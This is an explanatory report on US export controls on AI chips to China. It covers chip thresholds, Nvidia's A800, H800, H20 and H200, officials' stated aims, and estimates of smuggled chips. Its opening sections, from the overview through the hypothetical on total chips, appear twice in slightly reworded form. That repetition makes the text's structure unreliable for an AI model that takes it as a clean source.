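# Can AI export controls slow China's best models, or only its wider AI industry?

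## What the controls restrict, and the two things they might slow

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the memory those chips depend on, and the machines that make both. Limits on the most advanced chipmaking machines go back to 2018. The broad rules on chips date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and administers export controls, has revised them repeatedly. The rules require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright. For most of the period since 2022, officials have judged applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason not to.

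Whether the controls work depends on what they are for. A country can build one excellent model with far too few chips to serve it to everyone who wants it. People who argue about the controls often have different results in mind, so some conclude that they have failed because a Chinese model nearly matches the best American one, while others conclude that they are working because China has so few good chips, and both can have their facts right.

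### Chips, memory and chipmaking machines

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Running the model means multiplying those numbers with the user's data, billions of times for each answer. AI chips are processors that do this kind of arithmetic in bulk. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that the American firm Nvidia first sold for video games and that turned out to suit AI.

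Training finds the values of a model's parameters. Engineers feed the model text or images, measure how far its output falls from the right one, adjust the parameters to shrink the error, and repeat. For a leading model this takes thousands of chips running for weeks. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours for its V3 model, enough to occupy 2,000 chips for about 58 days. At two dollars an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at the Pentagon and now directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told Congress that this figure covers only the last, successful run (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*). It leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek's engineers ran to learn how to set up that run, the later fine-tuning, and everything the company spends on answering users.

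Running a finished model, as when it answers users, is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute (processing capacity), but a popular service produces enormous numbers of them, and models that "reason" use more compute per answer because they write out long workings before they reply. Laboratories also use inference in research, for instance to generate training data for the next model.

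No single chip can train a leading model in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among many chips. These have to exchange intermediate results many times a second, and if the links between them are slow, fast processors sit idle. American officials therefore took an interest in the links as well as the processors. Fortune (2023) explained that chips with very fast connections to one another are best suited to large data centres.

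A processor must also fetch the model's parameters from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, connected to it by many links. Without enough HBM, the processor sits idle. The problem is worst in inference, because a language model must reread its parameters for each new word it writes.

All these chips start as silicon wafers. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a far shorter wavelength, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation that does more computing for the same area and power. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, has produced 7-nanometre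 chips with DUV machines since July 2021, according to Allen. It can do this by exposing the same wafer several times, but the method gets slower and more wasteful with every further generation. A chip factory also needs equipment to etch, deposit and inspect very thin layers, and it depends on American firms for much of it.

Compute is easier to restrict than the data, methods and skilled people that building a model also takes. Data and methods cross borders over the internet, and people can change employers, but chips are physical goods that customs officers can count. Their supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and ASML makes lithography machines that these manufacturers depend on. Almost every step uses American tools or software. Under the "foreign direct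 product" rule, Washington therefore claims jurisdiction over items that foreign factories make with American technology, even if those items never enter the United States.

### The rules from 2018 to May 2025

The oldest restriction is on EUV machines. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who led research on compute policy at RAND, an American research institute, dates it to 2018. He credits both the Trump and Biden administrations with seeing that compute would be central and acting before ChatGPT caught the public's attention. Since the machines are Dutch, Washington had to persuade the Dutch government, which by 2019 was withholding the export licence that ASML needed. China may still have come close to getting them. Industry sources told Allen that in early 2020 ASML was poised to ship EUV machines to China and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European research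 laboratories. No EUV machine has legally gone to China.

The next controls covered chips. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that a new government restriction put about $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security published the general rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required licences for advanced AI chips and computers containing them, other goods for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips, even if the goods involved were not American. For processors, officials set the manufacturing threshold at 16 or 14 nanometres. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology and one of the controls' more persistent critics, objects in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that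 nobody in the industry considered 14 nanometres advanced by then, when the leading firms were already producing at 7 and 5.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the definition of a restricted chip and extended the licence requirement to many other countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it added controls on memory and equipment. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the controls, but news of the plan had leaked in July, and according to Heim, Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile enough HBM for the next few years.

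In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued two more rules. The Foundry Rule was meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering chips from TSMC through front companies, by moving contract manufacturing of advanced chips to a list of approved customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the Diffusion Rule, was much broader. It set licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide and added a control on the secret parameters of certain advanced models. Industry and several allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the formal repeal came only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then, the Bureau's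 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had also eased controls on chip sales to China itself, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

### How a threshold works, and how Nvidia stepped under it

An export rule cannot simply list products, because a manufacturer would rename them. The Bureau therefore defines a restricted chip by its performance. In the Bureau's 2022 rule a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a processing score of 4,800, where

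score = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

Multiplying by bits makes chips comparable. Arithmetic with shorter numbers is less precise but faster, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a score of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It narrowly met both conditions, while the newer H100 met them easily.

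Because the rule required both conditions, companies could still export a chip that fell short on either one. Nvidia left the processor alone and slowed the links. The resulting A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nvidia made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800. A Chinese industry source told Reuters that the H800's links ran at about half the original speed, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

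Government sources told Allen they had assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need the usual several years to design a new chip for the Chinese market. They had overlooked how Nvidia handles manufacturing defects. Each chip has spare parts and tiny fuses, which let the factory switch off any parts that are faulty. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, and almost at once had a chip it could legally sell in China.

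Former officials told Allen that people inside the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the correction did not come until October 2023. Over those twelve months, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. How many of those sales were A800s and H800s is not public, but Allen describes the number as enormous. Heim calls the 2022 thresholds a specification error and argues that the chips they allowed through enabled DeepSeek's rise. He describes this and several later episodes as "too little, too late".

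In the revised test, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. This covered the A800 and H800. Officials also foresaw that sellers could avoid the limit by selling more, smaller chips, since three chips that score 1,600 each add up to 4,800. They therefore added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and restricted any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip of 250 square millimetres that scores 1,600 has a density of 6.4 and needs a licence. A chip of 800 square millimetres with the same score has a density of 2 and doesn't, because officials reasoned that big, weak chips are an expensive way to build a large computer. For a middle band of chips, sellers only had to notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for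 an objection. Gaming chips not designed or marketed for data centres stayed outside the control unless they scored 4,800 or more.

The Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making a special product for China. Nvidia made one anyway, the H20, which met the 2023 limits with a weaker processor. It turned out to be very good at inference, just as inference was becoming more important to the best models. Triolo recounts that in April 2025 the Trump administration sent letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel requiring licences for chips of this kind too.

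Chips improve every year, so a fixed threshold like this excludes China from a growing share of what the industry makes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, sees this as the intended effect. Its paper *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues that the pressure mounts by itself as Chinese stockpiles age. But in Triolo's view, the thresholds lose touch with the commercial market, so the restrictions keep expanding with no clear gain in security from each expansion.

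### Delaying an achievement, or limiting the total

Export controls might affect a country's AI in two ways. They might delay a particular achievement, such as a model of a given ability, a military or cyber capability that depends on such a model, or a new generation of domestically made chips. Or they might limit the total amount of AI the country can develop and use across its laboratories, companies and public services.

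A hypothetical example shows how a limit on chips can hold back a country's wider AI industry without slowing its best models. Suppose one country has a million AI chips and its rival has 100,000 of the same quality. If the largest training run takes 50,000 chips, the rival can match it by using half its stock. That leaves the rival 50,000 chips for experiments, other laboratories and customers, while the first country has 950,000. The two countries' best models would still look equal. If the largest run grows to 200,000 chips, the rival can no longer keep the same pace even with its entire stock. It has to run all its chips for twice as long or find a method that needs less computing, so the limit on its total supply now delays its best models too.

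Heim wrote in April 2025 that it is "harder for export controls to affect individual training runs than an entire ecosystem". He compared compute to factory equipment: a firm with few production lines may still make a flagship product, but not in large quantities. He noted that American companies had spent only a fraction of their compute on training their leading models. But he thought the controls could later limit individual models too, if the largest training runs kept growing. Those runs had grown from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025, and he estimated that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

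The Foundation for American Innovation had made a similar argument in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. In the Foundation's view, the controls are less about stopping individual projects than about "constraining China's aggregate AI training resources".

Both pieces appeared after a Chinese laboratory had done what many people thought the controls would prevent. The timing is grounds for some suspicion, because changing the defence of the controls from "they will not have the best models" to "they will not have many of them" can look like a retreat, though that may not fully explain the change.

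## What the controls restrict, and the two things they might slow

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, the memory they depend on, and the machines that make both. Limits on the most advanced chipmaking machines go back to 2018. The broad rules on chips date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes and administers export controls, has revised them repeatedly since. The rules require exporters to apply for a licence but do not ban sales outright. For most of the period since 2022, officials have judged applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason not to.

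Whether the controls work depends on what they are for. Some people conclude that they have failed because a Chinese model nearly matches the best American one, while others conclude that they are working because China has few good chips. Both groups can have their facts right, because a country can build one excellent model with far too few chips to serve it to everyone who wants it.

### Chips, memory and chipmaking machines

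An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Running the model means multiplying those numbers with the user's data, billions of times for each answer. An AI chip is a processor for doing this arithmetic in bulk. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American firm Nvidia first sold for video games and which turned out to suit AI.

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters. Engineers feed the model text or images, measure how far its output is from the right one, adjust the parameters to reduce the error, and repeat. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips running for weeks. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported 2,788,000 chip-hours for its V3 model, enough to occupy 2,000 chips for about 58 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at the Pentagon and now directs an AI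 centre at a Washington think tank, told Congress that this figure covers only the cost of the final, successful run (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*). It leaves out the hundreds of experiments that taught DeepSeek's engineers how to set up that run, the later fine-tuning, and everything the company spends on answering users.

Answering users is a form of inference, which means running a finished model. A single answer takes very little compute (processing capacity), but a popular service produces an enormous number of them, and models that "reason" use more compute per answer because they write out long workings before they reply. Labs also use inference in research, for instance to generate training data for the next model.

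No single chip can train a leading model in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among many chips, which must exchange intermediate results many times a second. If the links between them are slow, fast processors sit idle. American officials were therefore concerned with the links as well as the processors. Chips with very fast connections to one another suit large data centres best (Fortune, 2023).

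A processor must also fetch the model's parameters from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by a great many connections. Without enough HBM, the processor sits idle. The problem is worst in inference, because the processor must fetch the parameters again for each new word the model generates.

All these chips are made on silicon wafers. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a far shorter wavelength, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. The industry labels chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations that provide more computing for the same area and power. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, has produced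 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, according to Allen. It does this without EUV by exposing the same wafer several times with a DUV machine, a method that gets slower and more wasteful with each new generation. Chip factories also need equipment to etch, deposit and inspect very thin layers, and they depend on American firms for much of it.

Compute was a natural target because chips are physical goods that customs officers can count. The other things needed to build a model are harder to restrict, since data and methods cross borders over the internet and skilled people can change employers. Chips also come through an unusually narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, three companies make nearly all the HBM, and TSMC cannot do without ASML. Almost every step uses American tools or software, and under the "foreign direct product" rule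 Washington claims jurisdiction over items that foreign factories make with American technology, even if those items never enter the United States.

### The rules from 2018 to May 2025

The oldest restriction concerns EUV machines. Lennart Heim, who led research on compute policy at RAND, an American research institute, dates it to 2018. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he credits both the Trump and Biden administrations with seeing, before ChatGPT caught the public's attention, that compute would be central. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch government, which by 2019 was withholding the export licence ASML needed. China may have come close to getting the machines. Industry sources told Allen that in early 2020 ASML was about to ship them and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European research laboratories, but the shipment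 never happened.

Chips came next. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that a new government restriction put about $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk, and on 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the general rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). These required licences for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, for other goods for Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment for making advanced chips. American citizens and residents also had to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips, even where the goods involved were not American. For processors, the manufacturing threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology and a persistent critic of the controls, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that this was already out of date. He says nobody in the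 industry regarded 14 nanometres as advanced by then, since the leading firms were producing at 7 and 5.

A year later, in October 2023, the Bureau tightened the definition of a restricted chip and extended the licence requirement to many other countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it targeted equipment and memory, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought HBM under control. News of the plan had leaked in July, and according to Heim, Chinese firms used the months before the rule to stockpile enough HBM for the next few years.

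In January 2025, the Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days. The Foundry Rule was meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering chips at TSMC through front companies, by tying contract manufacturing of advanced chips to a list of approved customers. The Diffusion Rule was much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out worldwide licensing for AI chips and added a control on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal followed only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing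 Commodities* (2026) had also loosened policy on sales to China itself, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

### How a threshold works, and how Nvidia stepped under it

An export rule cannot simply list products, because a manufacturer would rename them. The Bureau therefore defines a restricted chip by its performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a processing score of 4,800, where

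score = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

Multiplying by the number of bits makes chips comparable. Arithmetic with shorter numbers is less precise but faster, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both score 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore barely met both conditions, while the newer H100 met them easily.

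A chip that fell short on either condition could be exported, so Nvidia left the processor unchanged and slowed the links. The resulting A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Nvidia modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. A Chinese industry source told Reuters that the H800's links ran at about half the original speed, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

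Government sources told Allen they had assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would take the usual several years to design a new chip for the Chinese market. They had not accounted for Nvidia's ability to alter chips after production, which comes from the redundancy it builds in to cope with manufacturing defects. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, and within months had a chip it could legally sell in China.

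Former officials told Allen that people inside the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not correct it until October 2023. In the twelve months before the correction, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. The share from A800s and H800s is not public, but Allen describes the number of chips as enormous. Heim calls the 2022 thresholds a specification error and argues that the chips they allowed through enabled DeepSeek's rise. He describes this episode and several later ones as "too little, too late".

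In its revised test, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. This covered the A800 and H800. Officials also expected sellers to get around the limit by selling more, smaller chips, since three chips that score 1,600 each add up to 4,800. So they added a measure of performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and restricted any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip of 250 square millimetres that scores 1,600 has a density of 6.4 and needs a licence. A chip of 800 square millimetres with the same score has a density of 2 and doesn't need one, but building a large computer from such chips is expensive. For a middle band of chips, sellers only had to notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for an objection. Gaming chips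 not designed or marketed for data centres were restricted only if they scored 4,800 or more.

*All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), by the China research firm Rhodium Group, summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making a special product for China. Nvidia still made one, the H20, which met the 2023 limits and turned out to be very good at inference, just as inference was becoming more important to the best models. In April 2025, as Triolo recounts, the Trump administration sent letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel requiring licences for chips of this kind too.

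Chips improve every year, so a fixed threshold shuts China out of a growing share of what the industry makes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, sees this as the purpose of a fixed threshold in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), because the pressure grows without further action as Chinese stockpiles age. Triolo thinks the thresholds are losing touch with the commercial market, so the controls cover more and more chips with no clear gain in security.

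### Delaying an achievement, or limiting the total

Export controls might affect a country's AI in two different ways. They might delay a particular achievement, such as a model of a given ability, a military or cyber capability that depends on such a model, or a new generation of domestically made chips. Or they might limit the total amount of AI the country can develop and use across all its laboratories, companies and public services.

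An invented example shows how a limit on a country's total chips can hold back its wider AI industry without slowing its best models. Suppose one country has a million AI chips and its rival has 100,000 of the same quality. If the largest training run takes 50,000 chips, the rival can match it by using half its stock. The first country uses only a twentieth of its chips, which leaves 950,000 for experiments, other laboratories and customers, while the rival has 50,000 left. A comparison of only their best models would show no difference. Now suppose the largest run grows to 200,000 chips. Even using its entire stock, the rival would need twice as long to do the same training, unless it found a method that needed less computation. The limit on total chips would then delay its best models as well.

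Heim argued in April 2025 that it is "harder for export controls to affect individual training runs than an entire ecosystem". He compared compute to factory equipment, since a firm with few production lines may still make a flagship product, but not in large quantities. He pointed out that American companies had used only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models. But he thought the controls could affect individual models more in future if training runs kept growing. AI training had gone from using two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and he estimated that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to do the work of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

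The Foundation for American Innovation had made much the same argument in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. It argued that the controls are less about stopping individual projects than about "constraining China's aggregate AI training resources".

Both pieces appeared after a Chinese laboratory had done what many people thought the controls would prevent, so the move from "they will not have the best models" to "they will not have many of them" may be partly a retreat. But concern about the wider industry probably came earlier. By Allen's account, officials worried in December 2022, before DeepSeek existed, that sales of the A800 and H800 would spoil the policy's effect on China's AI "ecosystem". "Ecosystem" is Allen's word, from 2025, though, so it is better to look at what officials wrote at the time.

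### What officials have said they want

The best-known statement of the controls' aim came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, three weeks before the October 2022 rules. The United States had long used a "sliding scale", content to stay a couple of generations ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said this approach was out of date and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. This aim is about delaying China, and it concerns chips more than AI models. Sullivan also said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and he cited them as proof that export controls can "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their forces over time. This comes closer to limiting the total number of chips a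 country can get. He gave no number of years, or of chips, that would count as enough.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2022 rule mainly by citing military uses and repression. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. Although these concerns were specific, the licence requirement covered the entire country, partly because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion". Under this policy the armed forces draw on civilian technology, which makes it hard for a seller to tell which goods will end up in a weapons programme. Triolo finds this unconvincing. He argues that every large military borrows from civilian industry, and that there is so far no evidence that any of them has gained a decisive capability from a generative AI model.

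By October 2023 leading models had become central to the official case for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the tighter thresholds by saying some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its officials worried about "frontier" models that could help guide missiles, identify targets or carry out cyber attacks.

The wording of November 2026 is narrower still. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on renting chips in foreign data centres, is meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Officials exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product for a user, because it does not pose the same threat.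 A government that wanted to shrink Chinese AI across the board would hardly have made that exception. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", which is Sullivan's idea again. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the policy more broadly, as a long effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies need to "develop and deploy" leading models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

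In the official texts, the stated aim is mostly to protect particular achievements or a lead. But the controls reduce the number and quality of chips available to everyone in China, whatever the chips are for, and officials have to hope that the shortage affects the projects they worry about.

### What success would look like

If the aim is delay, the relevant measure is how long Chinese models take to match a capability after it first appears in an American model. Allen judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer, a lag of about half a year. Chipmaking can be measured the same way. Leading manufacturers were already producing at 5 nanometres when the October 2022 rules came out, and SMIC was still working to do so at scale in April 2025, which puts it at least two and a half years behind. Military capability is the reason officials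 give most often for the controls, but its lag is the hardest to measure because armies do not publish their results.

A lag proves little by itself. A half-year lag is a success for the controls only if it would have been shorter without them, say one month. Supporters have to show this, but nobody can observe how long the lag would have been if Nvidia had kept selling freely to China.

If the aim is to limit China's total compute, different evidence matters: how many chips China has, adjusted for quality; what its companies pay for an hour of compute; how many experiments its laboratories can run; and how many people and businesses they serve at home and abroad. In 2025 Heim estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China. This comparison also needs care, because American companies were spending far more on data centres and would have been ahead without any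 controls.

The Foundation for American Innovation argued in January 2025 that it was too early to judge the controls, since they had taken full effect only in October 2023 and a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. That was a fair point then, but by the same reasoning, the effect on either measure should have become visible between late 2025 and late 2026.

Four answers dominate the debate. The Foundation for American Innovation holds that the controls slow both China's best models and its wider AI industry, and slow them more as old chips wear out. Heim thinks they mainly slow the industry; he expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and did not consider that decisive. Many commentators in both countries concluded from DeepSeek that the controls slow neither for long, because engineers find ways to do more with less computing power.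 Allen grants that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector as intended, but rejects the claim that large numbers of advanced chips are unnecessary. Triolo believes the controls backfire because they have sped up China's own chip industry and cost American firms sales and, with them, money for research. He asks supporters of the controls, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" Jensen Huang also argued that the controls backfire when he was chief executive of Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in selling chips.

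## Chips bought, smuggled and rented abroad

Chinese companies buy the foreign AI chips that the US government allows, buy banned ones from smugglers, and rent others in data centres outside China. (The processors that TSMC made for Huawei through front companies are Chinese designs, so this report counts them with China's own production.) Nvidia publishes its sales, so the legal trade is fairly easy to follow. Estimates of smuggled and rented chips depend on court cases, customs records and a good deal of inference, because smugglers don't report their sales and data-centre operators rarely name their tenants.

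Chips also differ in performance, so most analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents". *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the usual method, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. This method ignores memory, so the H200, which has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, counts as one. It also undervalues the H20, which counts as about 0.15 but beats the H100 at inference.

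### Legal sales

In 2024 Nvidia sold Chinese customers roughly a million export-compliant chips, most of them H20s. For training, a million H20s are equivalent to only about 150,000 H100s. The 2023 thresholds had therefore removed most of the chips' potential usefulness for training, but much less of their usefulness for answering users.

Nvidia's chip sales to China nearly stopped in 2025. After the Trump administration demanded licences for the H20 in April, Nvidia could not ship it. In July the administration reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and few bought it.

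The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule covering chips that have a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the score of an H20 and more than three times the 4,800 threshold that had defined restricted chips since 2022. AMD's MI325X, the Bureau's other example, scores about 20,900. Officials seem to have picked the products first and then drawn the line just above them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over that line, and the presumption of denial still applies to them.

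A chip under the threshold gets case-by-case review only if the exporter meets several conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for American customers. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples of each shipment in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places.

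Most of these conditions protect American buyers. Only the 50% cap directly limits how much compute China gets, and it is loose. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, put the cap at 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the same post, the Bureau probably lacks the staff, or the legal reach inside China, to enforce the conditions on buyers.

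Both figures are upper limits, and actual sales started slowly. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from the small quantities of H200s Washington had approved for Chinese customers. Demand was also uncertain, since Beijing had not dropped its objections to Nvidia.

The rule also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200 for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, even though American officials could inspect a site there far more easily than one in China.

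### Smuggled chips

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China. He resigned in November 2026 and was back in the post within weeks. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. His admission should settle whether smuggling happens, because he had much to lose by making it, but he gave no quantities.

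C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, corporate data and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early attempt to estimate the total in a working paper that CNAS published in June 2025. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for whole servers averaged around 1,200 processors and listings for separate cards averaged 400. This implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, according to CNAS (2025), though Grunewald and Fist called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several dealers may advertise the same goods, and some may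 advertise goods they don't have. Stock on sale in one month also differs from the number of chips smuggled in over a year. Using a probabilistic model that combined the listings with press reports, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

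The research group Epoch AI had more cases to draw on. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch treats this as close to a minimum because much smuggling goes undetected. Its 90% range for the total is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. The true total could still be lower than the documented figure, since indictments are allegations and missing chips may not be in China. But the documented figure is the most reliable one available because it is based on specific shipments.

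Epoch estimates that the documented chips equal about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made at home, which implies a legal and domestic stock of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A million H200s under the January rule would add more to China's supply than all the smuggling in Epoch's median estimate.

#### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip supply chain. Patel and colleagues (2026) wrote on 12 November, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

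SemiAnalysis bases its estimate on a private model of where every AI chip is made and where it goes. More chips leave the factories than turn up in known data centres outside China, and the firm infers that much of the difference is inside China. Outsiders can't check this model, which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. However, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, presents a part of the argument that relies on public trade statistics.

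China's customs service records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan records. Much of the gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country of origin. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and a dealer there sends it on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore shows that many servers reach China through other countries, which is legal for ordinary servers.

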